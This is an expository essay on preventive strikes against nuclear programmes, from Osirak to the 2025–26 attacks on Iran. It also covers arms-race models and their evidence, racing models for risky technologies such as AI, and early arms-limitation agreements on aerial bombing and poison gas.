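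Defenders of the raid can point out that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. France also refused to help the Iraqi programme after the attack, which Fuhrmann and Kreps consider an indirect benefit of bombing. But the raid may have turned a slow programme under inspection into a faster, secret one. Nobody can be sure how far Iraq would have got if Israel had left the reactor alone.

Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the result of an attack depends on how advanced the target's programme is. A country that has only begun nuclear research may decide that rebuilding would cost too much, especially if foreign suppliers lose interest. One that can already make its own nuclear fuel can rebuild faster, and it will have officials and scientists with a stake in doing so. An attack may also convince its leaders that they need a bomb to prevent another. She presents this only as a plausible hypothesis,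 since there are so few cases.

The United States tried to destroy Iraq's nuclear programme from the air in 1991. Its target list at the start of the war included two nuclear sites, but inspectors later found about twenty. The inspectors, whom Iraq had to admit after its defeat, destroyed much of what the bombing had missed. In 1993, the United States fired cruise missiles at one surviving plant to punish Iraq for obstructing inspections. In 1998, American and British aircraft attacked Iraqi weapons programmes, but they seem to have hit only one site connected to nuclear work.

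The 2003 invasion of Iraq, which Debs and Monteiro use to illustrate their model, was by far the largest use of force against a suspected nuclear programme. American investigators concluded afterwards that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991. Before the war, most American intelligence agencies believed that Iraq had restarted it, but the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. Two weeks before the invasion, the IAEA reported that its inspectors had found no sign of a revival. Hundreds of thousands of people died as a result of the war.

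Israel had much better information when it bombed a building at al-Kibar, in Syria's Deir ez-Zor province, on 6 September 2007. It had photographs from inside the building that showed a North Korean type of reactor. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. American intelligence agencies were confident that it was a reactor but had found no plant for turning its fuel into bombs. Bush refused, and later wrote that an unannounced attack on a sovereign country would cause "severe blowback".

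Israel did not admit to the raid until 2018, and its silence made it easier for the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate. Syria denied that there had been a reactor and bulldozed the ruins. Few governments condemned Israel. Britain told the IAEA board in Farrey's statement, *Syria* (2026), that the agency's work had now established that Assad's government built an undeclared reactor at the site. Syria never rebuilt it, so this is probably the most successful attack on a nuclear programme. Syria had only one such site and depended on North Korea to build it.

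### Plans that governments abandoned

President John F. Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would join or at least tolerate action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. Kennedy's officials discussed sending Taiwanese saboteurs and using small nuclear weapons against Chinese plants.

After Kennedy's death, a State Department study argued that a few Chinese bombs would do little to change the balance of power and that an attack would only delay the programme. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided not to attack unless China provoked them. They knew less about the programme than they thought. In August, US intelligence had judged a test that year unlikely, and experts expected the first bomb to use plutonium, but China tested a uranium bomb on 16 October.

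The Soviet Union considered a similar attack five years later, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River. By then China had a small nuclear arsenal. In August 1969 a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union bombed Chinese nuclear sites. President Richard Nixon had told his advisers a few days earlier that a Chinese defeat would harm American interests. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders were preparing an attack or trying to frighten China into border talks, which began in October.

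In 1994 North Korea had most of the features that Fuhrmann and Kreps associate with an attack. It was highly autocratic and had fought a war against the United States. Its engineers had started to unload fuel from a reactor at Yongbyon, and the fuel contained enough plutonium for several bombs. William Perry, then the American defence secretary, later wrote that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it".

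American planners believed they could destroy the reactor at Yongbyon. But North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, and the planners expected a full war to cause hundreds of thousands of casualties. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) also thought North Korea might already have separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs, which a raid on the reactor would not have removed. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and helped bring about a deal that froze the reactor. The deal collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

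Fuhrmann describes several less familiar plans.

| Planner and target | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt: Israel's Dimona reactor | 1967 | Israel destroyed Egypt's air force on the first day of the war |
| Soviet Union: a South African enrichment plant | 1970s | Moscow asked Washington for help and got no encouragement |
| Libya: Dimona | 1981 | Libya sought help from Iraq and the Soviet Union, which showed little interest |
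| India: Pakistan's Kahuta plant | 1982–87 | India feared condemnation; Pakistan considered attacking Indian sites in 1984 |

Three of these four governments looked for a partner. Libya would have had trouble reaching Dimona on its own, but the Soviet Union hardly needed American bombers to destroy one plant in South Africa. It may have wanted a partner mainly to share the blame and to make sure that the United States would not object. Kennedy and the Soviet diplomat of 1969 made similar approaches, and in both cases the other superpower refused to cooperate.

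### Sabotage and assassination

Governments can also damage a nuclear programme covertly. A computer worm called Stuxnet got into Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in about 2009. It made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges around that time. Security researchers discovered the worm in 2010. Journalists later reported that the United States and Israel had built it, but neither government has admitted this.

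The attackers needed detailed knowledge of Iran's centrifuges and reportedly tested the attack on machines of the same type. American officials told reporters that it had delayed Iran by a year and a half or more. Outside experts were sceptical, because Iran's output of enriched uranium kept growing. The attack probably made the programme less efficient without stopping it. It killed no one and did not start a war, and American officials hoped it would persuade Israel not to bomb Iran.

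Killing scientists is a much older method. Jordan and Whitlark's *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists* identifies nearly 100 cases between 1944 and 2025 in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed a scientist to hold back a rival's weapons. At least four countries targeted scientists working for nine national programmes. In 1980 Israeli agents allegedly bombed the home of an Italian engineer whose company was supplying Iraq.

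Jordan and Whitlark doubt that killing scientists can stop a nuclear programme. Iran may have thousands of other nuclear scientists, and public anger over the killings can strengthen support for the government and its nuclear work. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, views the method more favourably. He told Reuters in *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026) that practical know-how can't survive bombing, although knowledge can. For example, a physicist who has built a working detonator is harder to replace than a textbook on detonators.

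### Iran in 2025 and 2026

In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran's nuclear programme was less likely than news coverage suggested, partly because Iran and Israel had never fought each other directly. They also doubted that an attack would work, because Iran had spread the programme over several known sites, might have undiscovered ones, and had enough experts to rebuild.

Iran and Israel exchanged missile and air attacks in April and October 2024. Israel also destroyed Iranian air defences and badly weakened Hamas and Hezbollah, the armed groups that many had expected to retaliate on Iran's behalf. In the earlier model of preventive war, this reduced the harm an attacker could expect. Meanwhile Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of this material, enough for ten bombs if enriched further.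 American intelligence agencies still believed that in 2003 Iran had stopped trying to build a warhead, while Israel maintained that Iran had secretly preserved parts of that work.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran was breaking its obligations, and Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States joined on 22 June, attacking the nuclear complexes at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Israel also killed at least 14 nuclear scientists and openly acknowledged it, which Jordan and Whitlark consider unusual.

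Prevention was clearly a central motive. Israel said repeatedly that it was fighting to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon (NPR, *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back*, 2025). President Donald Trump announced that the attacks had obliterated the programme. But Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported within days that the US Defense Intelligence Agency, in an early assessment, had estimated the delay at only a few months, and the White House called this assessment wrong.

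American agencies later estimated a somewhat longer delay, according to Reuters. Before the attack they thought Iran could make a bomb in three to six months if it chose to, and afterwards they thought it would need nine months to a year, which implies a delay of about six months. These estimates start from the moment Iran decides to build a bomb, so they don't measure whether the attack made that decision more likely.

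The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, less than two weeks after American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks. The strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, on the first day. Trump told members of Congress that Iran would otherwise have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said there was no evidence that Iran was building one.

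The American intelligence chiefs also disagreed with the president, and to some extent with each other. *Gabbard Says Iran Did Not Rebuild Nuclear Program After 2025 Strikes* (Hall and Schneid, 2026) describes written testimony to the Senate in which Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, said that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment plants. She left out that passage when she spoke, and said that Iran had been trying to recover from the damage to its nuclear infrastructure (Gabbard, 2026). Both statements could be true if Iran was repairing sites other than the enrichment plants. Under questioning, she added that Iran still intended to rebuild, while the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said that it was continuing its nuclear development (Jewish Insider, 2026).

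Prevention was one of several motives for the 2026 war. Fortune (2026) notes that officials also justified it as a way to pre-empt an Iranian missile attack, and that Trump said he wanted regime change while his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, denied that this was the aim. The choice of targets suggests that the nuclear programme was not the main concern. Israel hit some nuclear sites, including a uranium-processing plant in late March, but American forces concentrated on Iran's leaders, conventional forces and arms industry.

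There may have been few nuclear targets left that bombs could destroy. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, told Reuters that the remaining uranium was probably too deep underground. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, argued that Iran would find it harder to protect any future rush to build a bomb now that it had lost much of its air defence. Even so, after two months of war, American agencies had not changed their estimate of how long Iran would need to build one. Officials were considering a ground raid to seize the uranium at Isfahan.

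A ceasefire in April stopped most of the fighting until it collapsed in July. Grossi told the IAEA board in June 2026 that inspectors had not been able to check the 440 kilograms of uranium for almost a year. They believed that about half of it was in tunnels at Isfahan when the first war began. By November they still had no access to any of the sites bombed in 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that their only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

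The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was also worried about Iran's fourth enrichment plant. In Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency admits that it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Western governments accuse Iran of stonewalling. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replied that they were blaming the victim for a disruption the attackers had caused, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Press TV is an Iranian state channel, but the timing partly supports him, because the agency had planned to inspect the new plant on the day the bombing began.

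The attacks destroyed valuable equipment and made the rest of Iran's programme much harder to monitor, so governments have less evidence of whether Iran is building a bomb than they did in May 2025. In Debs and Monteiro's model, this raises the risk of a mistaken attack.

### Who attacks whom

Only four countries have had their nuclear programmes openly attacked to hold them back: Germany, Iraq, Syria and Iran. All were dictatorships or close to it. Their attackers were either at war with them or had fought them before. Israel and the United States carried out all the peacetime strikes, and the targets could do little to resist their air forces.

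Attackers have usually struck early. Osirak and the Syrian reactor had not started to operate, and each was the most important site in its programme. Iran's programme was much further along in 2025, with several enrichment plants and a stockpile it could move. The smaller delay to Iran's programme fits the view that bombing works best against a young programme with one vulnerable site. But states that strike early also know least about what the programme is for, as Israel's misreading of Osirak shows.

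Israel and the United States used secret methods against Iran for years before they bombed it. They had reportedly sabotaged its centrifuges by 2010, and attackers had killed ten of its scientists by early 2025. But in Syria, Israel bombed the reactor a few months after identifying it. Attackers tried sabotage and killings first when they had time and wanted to avoid a war. Horschig's *Turning a Blind Eye* compiles a newer dataset of preventive attacks between 1942 and 2023 and finds that they have become more common, though few of the countries responsible openly admit to them.

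No state has openly attacked the nuclear programme of a country that already had nuclear weapons in order to stop the programme from advancing. The Soviet Union came closest, with China in 1969. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona in 1991 and missed, but it was retaliating in a war it was losing. Iran struck the town of Dimona in the 2026 war, and Iranian state television called this retaliation for an attack on Natanz. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers that could carry nuclear weapons, but Ukraine targeted them because they were firing conventional missiles at its cities.

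Covert attacks may be an exception. Reuters reported in 2015 that the United States had tried to use a version of Stuxnet against North Korea around 2010, after the country's first nuclear test, but could not get it into the right computers. The New York Times reported in 2017 that President Barack Obama had ordered cyberattacks on North Korean missile tests. If these reports are right, nuclear weapons protected North Korea from bombs but not from attempts at sabotage. Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding about retaliation covers only targets without nuclear weapons, so it can't show that leaders would be equally willing to risk nuclear retaliation.

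### What is missing from the record

Researchers who study only known programmes will miss some of the effect of threats, because a leader who privately gave up the idea of a bomb for fear of an air raid had no reason to tell anyone. The effect is hard to identify even when a country gives up a programme publicly, as Libya did. In December 2003, nine months after the invasion of Iraq, Libya agreed to dismantle its nuclear equipment. Some American officials credited the invasion, but Libya had been seeking better relations for years and wanted relief from sanctions.

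Secret plans are missing too. Historians know more about Kennedy's options than about what Soviet, Chinese or Israeli leaders considered, because the American government has released many of its papers. The United States may therefore seem more interested in preventive attack partly because its archives are more open. Failed sabotage is also easy to hide. A factory manager whose pumps keep breaking may blame a supplier, and the agency that damaged them will not reveal what it did.

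States also choose which programmes to attack. Israel bombed Osirak and al-Kibar because a single raid could destroy each one, and the United States left Yongbyon alone because a raid might have started a war. If governments attack mainly when they expect to succeed at an acceptable risk, past attacks will have worked better on average than attacks on randomly chosen programmes would. The modest delays that Kreps and Fuhrmann found may therefore be close to the best that bombing can usually achieve.

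## Do arms races over new weapons lead to war?

A government that can't stop a rival's weapons programme can still try to outbuild it, as Truman did with the hydrogen bomb. In an arms race, each side builds up its forces in response to the other. Sir Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, wrote after the First World War that "great armaments lead inevitably to war". In the 1930s France, Britain and the United States failed to outgun Germany, Italy and Japan, and war still followed. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* describes how peace campaigners repeated Grey's warning during the Cold War, while hawks, invoking the 1930s, called them appeasers.

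### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who helped to invent mathematical weather forecasting, began writing equations for the causes of war while he was serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, compares their place in the study of arms races to that of supply and demand in economics. For two countries, A and B, the equations are:

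change in A's arms = k × B's arms − a × A's arms + g

change in B's arms = l × A's arms − b × B's arms + h

State A arms faster when state B has more weapons, and the constant k measures how strongly A reacts. A's own weapons slow it down because taxpayers get tired of paying for them, and the constant a measures this fatigue. The constant g stands for grievances, which would make A arm even against an unarmed neighbour. The corresponding constants for B are l, b and h.

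Suppose the two countries are identical, with a = 1 and g = 10. If k is below 1, each country's arms level off at 10/(1 − k) units, which is 20 when k = 0.5 and 100 when k = 0.9. If k = 1.1, each country's reaction to its rival outweighs its own fatigue, and both keep arming without limit. The table shows each country's arms if both start with none.

| Reaction to rival (k) | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Final level |
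|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 18 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 39 | 63 | 86 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 65 | 172 | 639 | None |

The second and third races are hard to tell apart after one year, but twenty years later one is levelling off and the other is more than seven times as large.

One country that reacts weakly can be enough to steady a race between two, because whether it settles depends on the product of their reactions (it settles if kl is less than ab). If A's reaction is 1.5 and B's is only 0.5, A settles at 100 and B at 60. Adding a third country can destabilize a race that would otherwise settle. Two countries with reactions of 0.6 would settle at 25 each, but if a third joins and each reacts to both of the others, each country's total reaction is 1.2 and the race never settles.

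Richardson's equations do not include a decision to attack. He thought that runaway growth could end in war, but a critic replied that infinite spending sounded more like bankruptcy. Richardson described the equations as showing "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They include no budget limit or strategy. They also represent only quantities, so they are a poor fit for a new weapon that makes the old ones useless.

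Richardson tested the model on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, and took the exponential growth in spending as support. Smith points out that spending would also grow this way if each country's arms industry were pushing it up, or if both sides were reacting to somebody else. Later researchers found only limited evidence of stable reactions between rivals. India and Pakistan seemed to follow the pattern from 1962 to 1997, but it broke down around when they openly became nuclear powers.

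### Counting races and wars

Richardson knew that many wars start without an arms race. He found that historians mentioned one before only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. But that count doesn't show whether a quarrel is more likely to end in war if the two sides have been in an arms race.

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace examined whether arms races lead to war, using 99 serious disputes involving major powers. For each dispute he estimated how fast each side's military spending had been growing and multiplied the two rates, so the score was high if both were arming quickly. War followed in 23 of the 28 disputes preceded by an arms race, compared with three of the other 71.

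The gap was so large that other researchers looked for flaws in it. Wallace had divided the world wars into pairs of countries, so a single war could supply many cases, such as Germany against Russia and Germany against France. *Arms Races and Escalation* (Weede, 1980) criticized this method early in the dispute. The pairs are not independent, since Britain would probably not have fought Germany in 1914 if Germany had stayed at peace with France and Belgium. Multiplying the two countries' growth rates was also risky, because a very fast build-up by one could produce a high score when the other was hardly arming.

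Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, counted each dispute once and defined an arms race as a build-up on both sides. In his data on major powers from 1816 to 1970, one in four disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, compared with about one in eight of the other disputes. With so few arms races in the sample, chance could easily explain the difference. Almost 77 percent of the wars came without a mutual build-up.

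Sample (1997) then reran the comparison in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, using several measures of arms races and several lists of disputes. The link held in every version, even without the disputed pairs from the world wars. With Diehl's measure and a larger set of disputes, 14 of the 53 disputes that followed an arms race became wars (26 percent), compared with 17 of the other 204 (8 percent). Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about three times in 10,000. Sample also found that many of the arms races Wallace and Diehl had counted as peaceful were between countries that were at war with each other within five years.

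Sample's result is much weaker than Wallace's. Nearly three-quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race did not become wars, and more than half of the wars began without a prior arms race. Sample also found no link between nuclear build-ups and war, according to the survey of this research in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). There have been few nuclear build-ups, though, and nuclear powers have other reasons to avoid fighting.

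All these studies started from disputes, so they would miss any arms race that kept the peace by making two countries too wary to get into a dispute. In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005), Gibler, Rider and Hutchison dealt with this by first listing the arms races between rivals from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. Rivals who raced had more disputes and more wars than rivals who didn't. This is the best evidence against the old advice that a country that wants peace should prepare for war, at least when two rivals both follow it.

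### Cause or symptom?

An arms race can predict a war without causing it. Two governments that expect to fight in two years, for example, will both order tanks, but cancelling the orders might not prevent the war. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, responded to Sample by asking researchers to find out whether the link between races and wars is direct, indirect or spurious. Gibler and colleagues tried to control for hostility that causes both races and wars, and still found the link. But hostility is hard to measure, and the governments that race are probably the ones that already have most reason to fear each other.

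Some arms races could also take the place of a war. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* treats racing as a result of uncertainty and a way for states to reveal information. A government that keeps building weapons at great expense shows that it can afford them and that it cares about the dispute. Its rival might then settle instead of fighting.

In "When Are Arms Races Dangerous?" (2004), the political scientist Charles Glaser asks whether a state that joined an arms race would have been safer holding back, given what it could know at the time. If not, racing was a rational response to a dangerous situation, and that situation is to blame for any war that followed. If so, the race itself made war more likely by frightening a rival that the state could have reassured. Glaser argues that racing makes most sense when attacking is easier than defending, when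 a state is in decline, or when a new technology wipes out its advantage.

### The dreadnought race

Britain faced that last problem in the 1900s. For years it had tried to keep a fleet as large as the next two navies combined. Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, ordered HMS Dreadnought, which entered service in December 1906. It had ten heavy guns where older battleships usually had four, and it was faster. It made every existing battleship second-rate, and Britain owned more of those than any other country. But American and Japanese designers were working on similar ships, so Britain could not have kept its old advantage for long even if it had not built Dreadnought.

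Germany had been building a large navy since 1898 under Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz. He expected it to remain weaker than the British fleet, but wanted it to be strong enough that Britain would lose too many ships by fighting it and would therefore treat Germany with more respect. In 1908 Germany decided to start building four large ships a year for the next four years.

A bad estimate of German shipbuilding then alarmed the British. In early 1909 ministers heard that Germany was ordering ships early and collecting guns, armour and nickel in advance. One of the people warning them ran an arms company that wanted orders. The government told Parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. Germany had nine at the end of March that year. The navy wanted six new ships in 1909, and some ministers thought four were enough. Crowds shouted "We want eight, and we won't wait",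 and the government eventually ordered eight.

Germany did not keep up with British shipbuilding. In 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, announced that Britain would build two ships for every one that Germany added to its existing plan. In Richardson's terms, this is a very strong reaction of 2, and the race could settle only if Germany's reaction was below a half. Germany's reaction was that weak because it needed the money for its army, and from 1912 it started only two or three large ships a year. When war came in August 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service, and Germany had 17.

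The First World War grew out of a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, and by then the naval race between Britain and Germany had cooled. A British squadron was visiting the German fleet at Kiel on the day Archduke Franz Ferdinand was murdered. A statistical study would still count Britain and Germany as a pair that raced and then fought. David Stevenson's *Armaments and the Coming of War* (1996) gives much more weight to the race on land, where Germany, France and Russia all enlarged their armies after 1911, than to the naval race.

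The naval race still did harm. It helped to push Britain towards France and Russia, and made many British officials think of Germany as the likely enemy. It also led to at least one proposal for a preventive attack. Fisher suggested to King Edward VII that the navy destroy the German fleet in harbour before it grew too large, as the British had seized the Danish fleet at Copenhagen in 1807. The king told him he must be mad. The Germans had feared such an attack, and in January 1907 a rumour that Fisher was coming caused a panic in Kiel. Glaser counts Germany's naval build-up as a mistake, which seems right, since Germany spent heavily on ships and ended up with more enemies.

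### The missile gap

In August 1957, the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States, and that October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In August 1958, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. The United States would have far fewer by then.

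President Eisenhower doubted the missile gap existed. American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union and found no sign of large numbers of missiles, but he could not say so without admitting to the flights. The photographs also covered too little territory to settle the matter. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and, as president, ordered more Minuteman missiles and sped up construction of Polaris missile submarines. In June 1961, American intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers. In September, after studying satellite photographs, they cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, though the real number was probably about four.

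The missile gap was enormous and in America's favour, but the government kept building. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because the air force and its supporters in Congress wanted many more. In 1967 he admitted that the United States had built a larger force than it needed, because in 1961 it had to guess what the Soviet Union would build. By 1967 the Soviet Union was catching up, and it passed the United States in intercontinental missiles in about 1970.

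Mistakes like these can make a race larger or keep it from settling, because governments react to what they think a rival has. With accurate estimates, the two countries in Richardson's model would settle at 20 units each (k = 0.5). If each believes that the other has 50 percent more weapons than it really does, they settle at 40. If each believes that the other has twice as many, k is in effect 1 and the race never settles.

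The missile gap did not lead to war, but Khrushchev's bluff about Soviet missile strength backfired. It persuaded the Americans to build missiles he couldn't match, which helped create the weakness he tried to correct by putting missiles in Cuba.

### Racing with a dangerous technology

An arms race can also end badly without war. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but some of them kept worrying until the first test in 1945, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues.

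Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this problem. They designed it with artificial intelligence in mind, but it applies to any race in which the first to finish gains a great deal. Each team draws a skill level at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill level minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster that ruins everyone.

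A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e = 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster. When e = 0, the teams don't care who wins, so none has a reason to cut corners.

Suppose e = 1 and one of two teams has a skill level 0.3 higher than the other's. Both teams know both levels. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, its rival could win by choosing just under 0.3, and would prefer a roughly 30 percent chance of success to losing. The leader therefore cuts its own safety level to 0.3. Its rival could then win only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster, so it gives up. The leader wins the race but has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster. With a lead of 0.9, that chance would be only 10 percent.

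The table gives the average chance of disaster, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. A higher µ means that skill matters more relative to risk-taking.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of skill (µ) | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
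| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Teams in this model are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own. A team that doesn't know its skill can't tell whether cutting corners would make the difference, while a team that knows it is weak will see that it has no other way to win. The authors thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this ignorance. They knew what resources they had, but not how hard the problem was.

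More competitors usually mean more danger. In the first two rows, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 percent if no team knows anyone's skill. More teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance of disaster is about 1 percent with five teams, compared with 3 percent with two. Extra teams never make the race safer when teams know nobody's skill or everybody's.

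Research involves luck, and a weaker laboratory sometimes wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore drop the earlier model's assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. They instead give each of two states a chance of winning that depends on its lead and on how "decisive" the race is. A state with a lead of 0.2 has a 55 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and an 88 percent chance when it is 10. Decisiveness is probably low when nobody knows how to build the technology, and high when the technology is an improved version of something that already exists.

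They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, since a little less caution gives a state a much better chance of winning. Their main model has only two states, but they note that states which know nothing about their own or their rivals' abilities take fewer precautions as the number of racers rises. They also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster. In 1979, for example, anthrax leaked from a Soviet weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, and a leak like that can happen whether or not a state is ahead. The more the loser's carelessness matters, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions.

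### Is it better to know how a rival is doing?

In these models, learning about a rival can make a race safer or more dangerous. States have less reason to cut corners on safety if they discover they are far apart, because the leader is secure and the other has little hope of winning, but they have strong reason to if they discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is usually stronger, so a race in which everyone's abilities are public is safer than one in which each state knows only its own. The reverse is true in very decisive races, which helps explain why Armstrong and colleagues, who assume the most decisive race possible, are much more worried about information. Even in their model, though, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when the teams are less hostile, as the last row of the table shows.

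How the weaker side behaves also depends on how hostile it is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can either wait until they understand a technology better or use it while it is still risky. In the model, a state that is behind but only moderately hostile or not very capable waits unless it catches up. A very hostile state that is not far behind takes the risk, and the world would be safer if that state caught up.

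This complicates Sarah Kreps's argument that openness would make competition over AI less dangerous. Openness can reassure two close rivals, but it can also lead both to believe that a slightly riskier shortcut would win the race. It could therefore reduce the risk that one government bombs the other while raising the risk that either causes an accident at home.

The historical cases mostly favour openness. In 1909 and again in the late 1950s, a government greatly overestimated its rival's progress, and accurate figures would have removed the main argument for building more. But both were races to produce large numbers of a weapon that already worked. The models describe races for a single prize, with a technology that might harm the winner, and nobody has tested them on enough real races to know whether their percentages mean anything. They may be more useful for showing that it matters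 what governments are open about. A state could publish what it has learned about preventing accidents without revealing how close it is to finishing. Even this might help less than it should, since *Safety Not Guaranteed* also shows that governments may respond to a safer technology by using it sooner.

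## When have states agreed to limit a new weapon instead?

Two rivals in an arms race could often keep the same relative strength for much less money if both agreed to build less. The Baruch Plan failed to produce such an agreement on nuclear weapons, but governments have agreed to limit several other new weapons, sometimes before anyone knew how to use them. One of these limits lasted thirty years, and another collapsed within a year of the first major war that tested it.

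### Bombs from balloons

In 1899 delegates from 26 countries met in The Hague at the invitation of Tsar Nicholas II of Russia. His government could not easily afford to match the new artillery that Austria-Hungary was buying, so it had a practical reason to want limits. The delegates would not limit armies or guns, but they agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons.

The delegates knew little about attacks from the air. Austrian forces had sent unmanned balloons with bombs over Venice in 1849, with little effect, and in 1899 nobody could steer a balloon well enough to hit a particular target. The delegates first favoured a permanent ban, but William Crozier, an American army captain, persuaded them to make it temporary. He argued that bombs from existing balloons would fall on anyone, but that a future airship might be accurate enough to shorten a war.

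Governments gave up nothing under the ban while balloons were useless as bombers, and the ban lapsed just as aircraft were improving. Ferdinand von Zeppelin flew his first airship in 1900, and the Wright brothers flew an aeroplane in 1903. A second conference renewed the ban in 1907, but Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan refused to sign. An Italian pilot dropped bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya in 1911, and German airships began bombing Britain in 1915. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a study of how a technology's civilian uses affect arms control, notes that the German military eventually decided the raids did too little damage to justify the effort of building the airships. Aeroplanes replaced them as bombers.

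### Poison gas

The 1899 conference also banned shells whose only purpose was to spread harmful gas. Alfred Mahan, an American naval officer, voted against it. He argued that nobody had a working gas shell, so the delegates were deciding in ignorance. He also doubted that gas was crueller than sinking a ship at night and drowning its crew. The United States stayed out of the agreement, but France and Germany joined.

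Both countries tried irritant gases early in the First World War. On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres, in Belgium, released more than 150 tons of chlorine. Because the gas came from cylinders, German officials could argue that they had fired no gas shells. Their commanders knew so little about what the gas would do that they kept too few troops ready to advance through the gap it opened. Britain used chlorine five months later, and both sides went on using gas until 1918. It killed roughly 90,000 soldiers without breaking the deadlock.

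The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Governments could still make and store them, and many reserved the right to retaliate. In Vaynman and Volpe's view, banning only use made compliance easier to check, because a gas attack is hard to miss, while a gas factory looks much like any other chemical plant. Italy still used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China, both against opponents that could not retaliate in kind.

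The main powers in the Second World War all had poison gas, but only Germany had nerve agents, which were far deadlier than chlorine. Hitler's advisers told him in 1943 that the Allies probably had them too. One reason, reportedly, was that American journals had stopped mentioning related chemicals. Georgy Flyorov had correctly inferred the existence of the American bomb project from a similar silence about fission, but this time the Americans were protecting research on insecticides. In 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to study a gas attack on Germany. They advised against it because they doubted that gas would be decisive and expected Germany to retaliate.

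Fear of retaliation was probably the main reason the ban held. Armies also disliked a weapon that could slow their own advance. Moral scruples can't explain Germany's restraint on the battlefield, since the same government was murdering people in gas chambers.

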